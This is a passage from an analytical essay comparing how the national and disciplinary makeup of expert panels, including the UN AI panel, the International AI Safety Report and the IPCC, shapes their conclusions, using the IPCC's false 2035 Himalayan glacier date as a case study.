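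The UN panel says less about cyberattacks than the safety report does, although events between the two reports might have led it to say more. The safety report used evidence published before December 2025. By July 2026, the UN panel could also describe Anthropic's Mythos model, which had found many previously unknown flaws in widely used software. The best score on CyberGym, a test in which AI agents reproduce known software flaws, had risen to 83.1 percent, from 66.6 percent for the previous generation of models. The UN panel describes all this in a long box, but its summary gives cyberattacks only one short sentence of their own. Newer evidence is a better explanation for the panel's firmer wording on loss of control than for how little its summary says about cyberattacks.

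#### What members brought with them

The UN panel's mix of disciplines is harder to separate from its mix of countries. Its members include specialists in ethics and social impact as well as computer scientists, and the report draws on some members' own research. Its figures on neglected languages come partly from a paper co-written by Anna Korhonen, the Finnish member. It also cites work on African languages by a team led by Tuka Alhanai, the member from the United Arab Emirates. Sonia Livingstone, the British member, studies children's use of digital technology and may have similarly influenced the passages about child safety.

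Appointing these people probably changed what the panel covered. But their fields of research explain the change better than their nationalities do, since neither Korhonen nor Alhanai comes from a country where the neglected African languages are widely spoken. A Kenyan or Canadian linguist with the same interests could have brought in the same research.

The UN report's co-chairs are Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. When the report came out, Bengio stressed that science can't guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm, while Ressa said that the forces driving AI forward "are not the forces that will deliver its benefits" (United Nations press release). Either country or profession could explain this difference. It was only a difference in emphasis, because Ressa also warned of risks to "our species" in the same statement.

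The staff who supported the experts may have mattered too. The UN lists nine rapporteurs from its agencies and departments. Three came from UNESCO, which works on education and culture, and two from the UN human rights office. The safety report's secretariat had staff from Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and from the UK AI Security Institute. The British government also commissioned the report, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. These lists don't show how much the staff influenced either text, but the reports cover different subjects, and each report's subjects match the interests of its staff's employers.

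A direct test would give both groups the same mandate. Researchers could ask each of the safety report's writers and the UN panel's members to independently divide 1,400 words among the same dozen risks. If the UN members still gave more space to unequal access, the difference in mandates could not fully explain the result. The researchers would then have to compare people in the same field, such as African and European specialists in machine learning, to separate the effect of nationality from that of discipline. With 40 people in one group and 33 in the other, they could detect only large differences.

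### How each group handled disagreement

The UN panel's report may be broad partly because, according to its disclaimer, no member has to endorse every point. If each member can add a subject that matters to them without persuading all 39 colleagues, a panel with varied members may produce a longer list of risks. The same people might have produced a shorter list if they had all had to agree on it.

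The safety report's disclaimer goes further, stating that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or the governments that supported the work. In the introduction, Bengio and his team acknowledge that contributors "differ on some points".

Both groups describe disagreements among other researchers. The UN panel, for example, contrasts a forecast that AI will add less than 1 percent to productivity over ten years with a scenario in which output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply. But neither group identifies which of its own contributors disagreed about what, so readers cannot compare the dissenters' countries and employers. That comparison was possible for SAGO because it named the three members who objected to studying laboratories.

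### The United States and the 2026 safety report

The United States had a nominee on the safety report's advisory panel in 2025 but is not among the countries listed in the 2026 edition. Bengio confirmed that the American government had commented on earlier versions and then declined to back the final one. It is unclear whether officials disliked the content or were avoiding international commitments in general. The United States also left the WHO and the Paris Agreement in January 2026.

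Before American officials withdrew their support, the writers may have accepted some of their comments or softened passages in the hope of keeping that support. Researchers could look for such edits by comparing the drafts that the officials saw with the published report. The refusal itself could not change the wording, because the writers did not need any government's approval. At an IPCC approval session, an American delegation with the same objections could have delayed approval of a sentence until others agreed to change it.

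The decision also left most American expertise in place. About a third of the writers worked for American organisations, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed the report. The list of governments behind the report changed much more than the national makeup of its writers. The United States was not among the nominating countries, so that list alone does not show the American contribution.

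Other governments may still come to take the report less seriously if the United States, which has the most leading AI companies, does not endorse it. Future editions might also contain more mistakes about American policy if US officials stop commenting on drafts.

### Do AI experts in different regions worry about different risks?

If experts' views of AI risk varied greatly by region, changing a panel's national makeup would be more likely to change its conclusions. Recent surveys include people from many countries but offer little direct comparison between regions.

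The newest study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers in between. The experts rated how severe the harm from 24 risks would be over the next five years if nobody took extra precautions. They also estimated the chance of a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

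| Risk | Average severity, from 1 to 5 | Average chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power and unfair sharing of benefits | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The experts were 79 percent European or North American, yet they rated concentrated power almost exactly as severe as weapons and cyberattacks. Of all the experts, 23.5 percent put it among their three greatest concerns, the second-highest share. In a Council on Foreign Relations survey of 350 experts, 68 percent expected the productivity gains from AI to go mainly to advanced economies or a few private actors. A panel can therefore consider concentrated power a serious risk without having a majority from the Global South.

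The Delphi study gives another reason to think that the safety report's summary leaves out concentrated power because of the report's scope. Six of the report's 33 writers are among the study's co-authors, many of whom took part as experts. The study doesn't show how those six answered, but they belong to a professional community that ranks concentrated power near the top.

Saeri and colleagues present their main results for the experts as a whole, but they have published the data, so others could compare regions. The comparison would be weak because only about 57 of the experts came from outside Europe and North America. Researchers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a regional difference in how often experts named concentrated power only if the two groups differed by roughly 18 percentage points. The groups would be even smaller for severity ratings, because experts rated only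 the risks they knew about, and as few as 34 people rated some of them.

A much larger survey by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), *What are AI researchers worried about?*, could give a better answer. It covers 4,260 researchers who replied in the summer of 2024. Of these, 714 worked in low- and middle-income countries, although 60 percent of that group were in China or India. When asked to name their biggest worry, 10.6 percent of researchers said malicious use, 8.8 percent said misinformation, and about 4 percent each said concentration of power, inequality, and keeping AI under control. When asked directly, a large majority also said they worried that AI would harm some people more than others.

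O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences on major issues between researchers in the United Kingdom and the rest. They compared worries by gender and type of employer, but not between richer and poorer countries. Eight percent of women named bias, compared with 4 percent of men. The sample is probably large enough to detect a similar gap between regions, for example if 4 percent of researchers in rich countries and about 7 percent elsewhere named inequality.

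Even that comparison would leave out many people. The survey was in English, and O'Donovan and colleagues recruited only researchers who had posted papers in English. Only about 5 percent of those invited completed it. A Brazilian sociologist who writes about AI in Portuguese might have different worries from a Brazilian engineer who publishes in English, and only the engineer would have been invited.

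An interview study, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), does tentatively suggest a regional difference. People familiar with AI research in China reported widespread doubt there about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. A Chinese professor said companies there "just want to use AI to make some money". Several participants described similar doubts in Germany and the United Kingdom, and one contrasted them with Silicon Valley's "completely different mindset". If they are right, the main division on this question is between Silicon Valley and everywhere else, and counting panel members from the Global South would not reveal it. But the study had few participants, some of whom were describing other people's opinions, and its discussion section calls the international comparison speculative.

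Public statements give a different impression of China than the interviews do. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a collection of statements in which leaders from both China and the United States express concern about intelligence explosions and loss of control. These statements don't contradict the interviews, because leaders may worry about risks that most researchers dismiss, or may express concern for diplomatic reasons. The paper also cites evidence that American companies define and test for dangerous capabilities more systematically than Chinese ones.

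Comparisons of official documents can also make countries look more alike than they are. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) examines 44 American and Chinese documents but analyzes in detail only the subjects on which the two countries overlap moderately or strongly. That makes sense for planning talks, but it leaves out the subjects on which Chinese and American panel members would be most likely to disagree.

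## Whether panels should be balanced by nationality

The UN allows no country more than two seats on its AI panel. Whether such a rule is worth having depends on its purpose. Supporters of national balance argue that it makes a panel's conclusions more accurate, that it is fair to the people affected, or that it makes governments more willing to use the report. Only the argument about accuracy depends on whether a panel's national makeup changes its conclusions. IIED (2026), a research institute in London, similarly cites fairness, quality and usability as reasons for the IPCC to engage with Indigenous knowledge.

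### What each argument assumes

Balancing a panel by nationality makes it more accurate only if three conditions hold. Experts from different countries must know different things or judge the same evidence differently. Those differences must change the panel's conclusion, which is a composition effect. The change must also improve the conclusion more often than not. The third condition can fail even when the first two hold. In the 2021 study of COVID-19's origin, nationality probably helped raise the rating for frozen food above what the evidence supported.

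According to the fairness argument, people who will suffer from a risk, or pay to reduce it, should have a part in assessing it, and an expert from their country gives them one. This argument doesn't depend on whether nationality changes a panel's conclusions, just as a defendant has a right to a lawyer even if the verdict would be the same without one. But an expert does little to make a panel fair if the other members never listen.

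The argument for national balance is weaker where it assumes that an expert can represent a country's people. A professor in Lima may know little about how a village in the Andes copes with drought. Balancing by country also represents people unequally. Saint Kitts and Nevis, with about 50,000 people, has one member on the UN's AI panel, while China, with 1.4 billion, has two.

The argument that balanced panels make governments more likely to use reports assumes that governments trust reports more when their own scientists helped write them, that this trust leads them to act on the reports, and that the reports are good enough for acting on them to help. This argument could also hold if a panel's national makeup had no effect on its conclusions. A minister in Nairobi may rely on a report because a Kenyan author can vouch for how the team handled the evidence, even if the text would have been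 the same without that author.

People inside the IPCC give all of these reasons. For *(How) Does Diversity Still Matter for the IPCC?*, Standring and Lidskog (2021) interviewed IPCC authors, staff and government contacts. They distinguish "substantive" reasons, which are about better knowledge, from "instrumental" ones, which are about credibility. They also describe a "co-productive" logic, named after the idea that knowledge and the institutions that produce it shape each other. Örebro University's summary of the study, *What does diversity mean for IPCC?*, mentions benefits for the people brought in and for the organisation. One interviewee said that IPCC authors join international networks, which helps them publish in leading journals later.

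Another interviewee told Standring and Lidskog that six well-chosen white European men could write a very good report on any aspect of climate change, but that it would have "a fraction of the impact". This person was evidently more convinced by the argument that balance helps reports get used than by the argument that it makes them more accurate.

The same interviewee described how one group of IPCC officers chose authors. They first voted for the best-qualified scientists, then considered people staff had proposed to improve regional balance and diversity. These steps accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the authors' time, and the officers used the rest to fill gaps in disciplines. This order would be odd if accuracy were the main goal, because discipline affected the judgments of medical panels more clearly than nationality did.

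### Two panels with the same conclusion

Suppose two panels study a crop disease, one with members from three countries and the other with members from forty, and both conclude that the disease will probably spread. Readers may have better grounds for believing the forty-country panel, even though its conclusion is the same and therefore no more accurate.

Suppose a reader gives the conclusion a 50 percent chance of being right. Either panel would endorse it 90 percent of the time if it were right. If it were wrong, the three-country panel would still endorse it 30 percent of the time, but the forty-country panel would do so only 15 percent of the time, because someone on it would be more likely to know of contrary evidence. An endorsement from the three-country panel should therefore raise the reader's estimate to 75 percent, and one from the forty-country panel should raise it to 86 percent.

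The reader should trust the forty-country panel more than the three-country panel only if it accepts false conclusions less often. The accuracy argument for balancing panels can therefore hold even if national makeup made no difference in one case, but it fails if national makeup never makes a difference.

The forty-country panel may also be fairer, and more governments may act on its report. Neither advantage depends on how often its conclusions would differ from the other panel's, so organisers can defend balance on these grounds without claiming that it makes conclusions more accurate.

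### The false date for the Himalayan glaciers

In a 2007 chapter on Asia, IPCC authors wrote that the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was "very high" if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. According to *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation* (Cogley, 2010), that would have required the glaciers to lose ice 25 times as fast after 1999 as they had between 1960 and 1999.

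The error counts against the accuracy argument because nearly all the authors came from the region. *Asia* (Cruz, Harasawa and colleagues, 2007) lists ten main authors from China, India, Iran, Japan, Mongolia, the Philippines, Russia and Vietnam. Both review editors and all but one of the 13 contributing authors also came from Asia.

Yale Climate Connections (2010) traces the passage to an April 1999 article in the Indian magazine Down To Earth. The magazine attributed the 2035 date to a study by the Indian glaciologist Syed Hasnain, but the study gives no such date. The magazine also misquoted a Russian glaciologist, V. M. Kotlyakov, printing 2035 where he had written 2350. His forecast was for all the world's glaciers outside the polar regions, which he said would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres. The Himalayan glaciers cover only about 33,000 square kilometres.

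An arithmetic mistake points to the magazine as the source. One glacier retreated 2,840 metres in 121 years, or about 23 metres a year. The magazine and the IPCC chapter both give 135 metres a year, which is 2,840 divided by 21 instead of 121. The correct figure appears in the report that the chapter cites for the passage, by the conservation group WWF.

Several people questioned the claims before publication. The table draws on review comments recorded by the IPCC (2006) and on accounts by Yale Climate Connections and The Hindu.

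| Who commented | Objection | What the authors did |
|---|---|---|
| David Saltz, Israel | The text said both that the glaciers would disappear and that 100,000 square kilometres would remain | Left the contradiction |
| Poh Poh Wong, Singapore | Without figures from outside Asia, the authors could not show that Himalayan glaciers were retreating fastest | Replied that they had revised the section, but added no such figures |
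| Hayley Fowler, United Kingdom | Some glaciers in the western Himalaya seemed to be growing | Replied that they could not get hold of the papers, and left the text |
| Government of Japan | Questioned the probability of the melting | Added "likely" to the sentence on shrinking, but left the 2035 claim |
| Government of India | A "very drastic conclusion" in the draft summary needed a reference | Removed it from the summary, but not from the chapter |

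Georg Kaser, an Austrian glaciologist who worked on another volume of the assessment, said he had also written to Murari Lal, one of the chapter's four coordinating lead authors, a few months before publication. Lal said he never received the letter, according to press reports quoted in Climate Audit's *Glaciers and Sunday in England* (2010).

The people who objected came from inside and outside Asia, and Saltz needed no special knowledge of glaciers to notice the contradiction. RealClimate (2010), a blog by climate scientists, points out that the IPCC had leading glacier experts, but they were working on the physical science volume, which has a sound 45-page chapter on snow and ice. A wide range of reviewers also failed to prevent the error. According to the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report (AR4)* page, the volume on impacts had 1,181 expert reviewers from 92 countries, and 41 governments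 also reviewed it. No Indian expert or official challenged the passage in the chapter, and The Hindu concludes that India's reviewers had read only the 20-page summary.

The case suggests a danger in choosing a chapter's authors almost entirely from the region it covers. In five of the report's seven regional chapters, at most one contributing author came from elsewhere, and some IPCC scientists complained that this way of choosing authors overlooked leading experts. Kaser would probably have removed the date if he had been on the Asia team, but because he knew about glaciers, not because he was Austrian.

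The error also does not show that Indian experts exaggerate melting. In 2009 India's environment ministry published a discussion paper suggesting that the glaciers are responding to the climate of up to 15,000 years ago, which Cogley calls a "no-less mistaken conjecture". National interests could have favoured either overstating or understating the melting. India relies on meltwater but has generally opposed limits on its emissions, according to The Conversation's *Two-thirds of glacier ice in the Himalayas will be lost by 2100*.

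In January 2010 the IPCC admitted that its standards of evidence "were not applied properly" (*Climate Change Authority Admits Mistake*, MIT Technology Review, 2010). It later replaced the passage with a statement that many Himalayan glaciers are retreating (IPCC errata). One famous mistake can't show whether regional teams make more errors than mixed ones, but researchers could find out by checking a random sample of claims from chapters with different mixes of authors.

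### Expertise, shared training and loyalty

Reserving seats for some countries could keep out better-qualified people from others. The risk is greatest where governments nominate badly. One of Standring and Lidskog's interviewees said some countries put forward senior men who "often don't know anything about climate change", and other countries nominate nobody. *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel* (Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell, 2025) reports that only half of developing countries' focal points submitted names for the IPCC's 2007 assessment, compared with more than 90 percent in developed countries. Selectors can partly make up for this by searching for candidates themselves. They may also need to look beyond publication counts, which can understate the expertise of scientists in regions where research works differently.

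A less qualified member can make a panel more accurate by making different mistakes from everyone else. Suppose six glaciologists trained at the same institute all catch the same 60 percent of errors and miss the rest. A seventh from the institute would add nothing, but a weaker colleague who catches only 30 percent, independently of the others, would raise the total to 72 percent.

The benefit disappears if the colleague from another country also trained at that institute. Shared training and close collaboration are common among IPCC authors. *Whose Views?*, an article from CIPS, a research centre at the University of Ottawa, describes a writing team of about 270 with a core of 20 to 30 people who work together extensively, mostly on large modelling projects. Most of the core are from continental Europe. Adding a Brazilian who already worked with them would increase the number of countries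 more than the range of views. Selectors who want accuracy should therefore consider candidates' training, methods and co-authors as well as their nationality. Shared training weakens the argument about use less, since a government may trust its own citizen wherever that person studied.

Members chosen partly for their country may also feel obliged to defend it. The fairness argument can encourage this if people start to treat members as representatives of their compatriots. Panels can ask members to serve in a personal capacity and declare conflicts of interest, but these rules help little when a member's employer answers to the government. Limiting each country's seats helps more, because a government that controls two of 40 members has much less influence than one that controls half. However, where one objection can block a text, including more countries increases the number of governments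 that might use an expert to block it. A wide mix of countries is therefore safer where members can disagree without stopping the report.

### Do governments use reports more when their own experts write them?

Bert Bolin, the IPCC's first chair, thought panels should be balanced by nationality. Hughes and colleagues recount that when developing countries objected to accepting the first report, he said that many countries "simply do not trust assessments" made without their scientists and policymakers. He knew those governments well, but his remark covers policymakers as well as scientists, so governments might trust a report because their own officials reviewed and approved it, whoever wrote it.

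Some of the IPCC insiders and researchers who spoke with Hughes and colleagues thought that approving the outline and reviewing drafts would be enough to win governments' support. If they are right, the authors' nationality may add little to that support.

Having many of a country's experts on a panel doesn't guarantee its government's support. The US government stopped taking part in the current IPCC assessment and declined to back the 2026 AI safety report, although both have many authors who work in the United States.

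Errors can undermine the trust that representation was supposed to build. Harold Shapiro, who chaired the outside review of the IPCC after the glacier mistake, said that the errors "did dent the credibility of the process", according to Inside Climate News' *IPCC Procedures Get Tough Rebuke from Distinguished Panel*. The Asia chapter's authors were highly representative of the region, but this did not protect the IPCC's reputation.

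Researchers could test the argument by comparing countries whose nominees the IPCC narrowly accepted with countries whose nominees it narrowly rejected. They would count how often each government cited the finished report in its climate plans. The IPCC accepts about one nominee in four, so there should be many close decisions, but researchers would need its confidential selection records to identify them.

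### Matching remedies to problems

Organisers can address some of these problems without changing a panel's national makeup. The glacier error is a useful test of each measure.

| Measure | Problem it addresses | Would it have prevented the glacier error? |
|---|---|---|
| Authors step aside from comments by their own governments | Possible favouritism | Probably not |
| Authors publish reasons for accepting or rejecting edits | Unexplained decisions | Only if someone had checked the reasons against the text |
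| Members sign dissents | Hidden disagreement | Only if one of the authors had doubted the date |
| Parallel panels answer the same question | Not knowing whether makeup matters | Probably, if another panel had checked the date independently |
| Staff search for regional literature | Missing local evidence | Only if they had also checked its quality |
| Panels pay for authors' time and journals | Unequal ability to contribute | Possibly |

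One response to the finding that IPCC authors more often accept comments from the countries where they work is to have them step aside from decisions on those comments. But this could exclude the person best able to judge whether a comment is correct. A better version would let that author advise colleagues in writing and have the colleagues decide.

The IPCC already publishes authors' replies to comments, but this does not ensure that authors make the changes they describe. In the glacier section, the authors answered eight comments by saying that they had made revisions, but Yale Climate Connections found that the text had not changed in five of those cases. To correct such failures before publication, review editors or staff would have to compare the replies with the new draft.

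Signed dissents, like those of three SAGO members, let readers see who disagreed and whether the disagreement follows national lines. Scientists whose employers might punish them for dissenting would be reluctant to sign, so a panel could also publish anonymous ratings.

Parallel panels are the only measure in the table that could directly show whether national makeup changes a panel's conclusions. Running several panels of each national mix would be impractical for a whole IPCC report but feasible for a few important findings.

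Searching regional literature could add missing local studies, but it would also turn up unreliable material, such as the regional magazine article that gave the false glacier date. Specialists would need to check the results.

Paying panel members for their time would help a balanced membership list reflect who does the work. The IPCC's trust fund covers travel for authors from developing countries, but the IPCC doesn't pay authors for their time. Hughes and colleagues report that some drop out as the workload grows but remain listed on the chapter. The list can then be balanced even when most of the people still writing come from rich countries.

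Lack of access to journals may have contributed to the glacier error. For the 2007 assessment, staff arranged free access for the physical science volume's authors, but the Asia chapter belonged to the volume on impacts. The chapter's authors told several reviewers, including Fowler, that they could not find or open the sources the reviewers had suggested. Lack of access can't be the whole explanation, because another section of the chapter cites at least one of the papers Fowler recommended.
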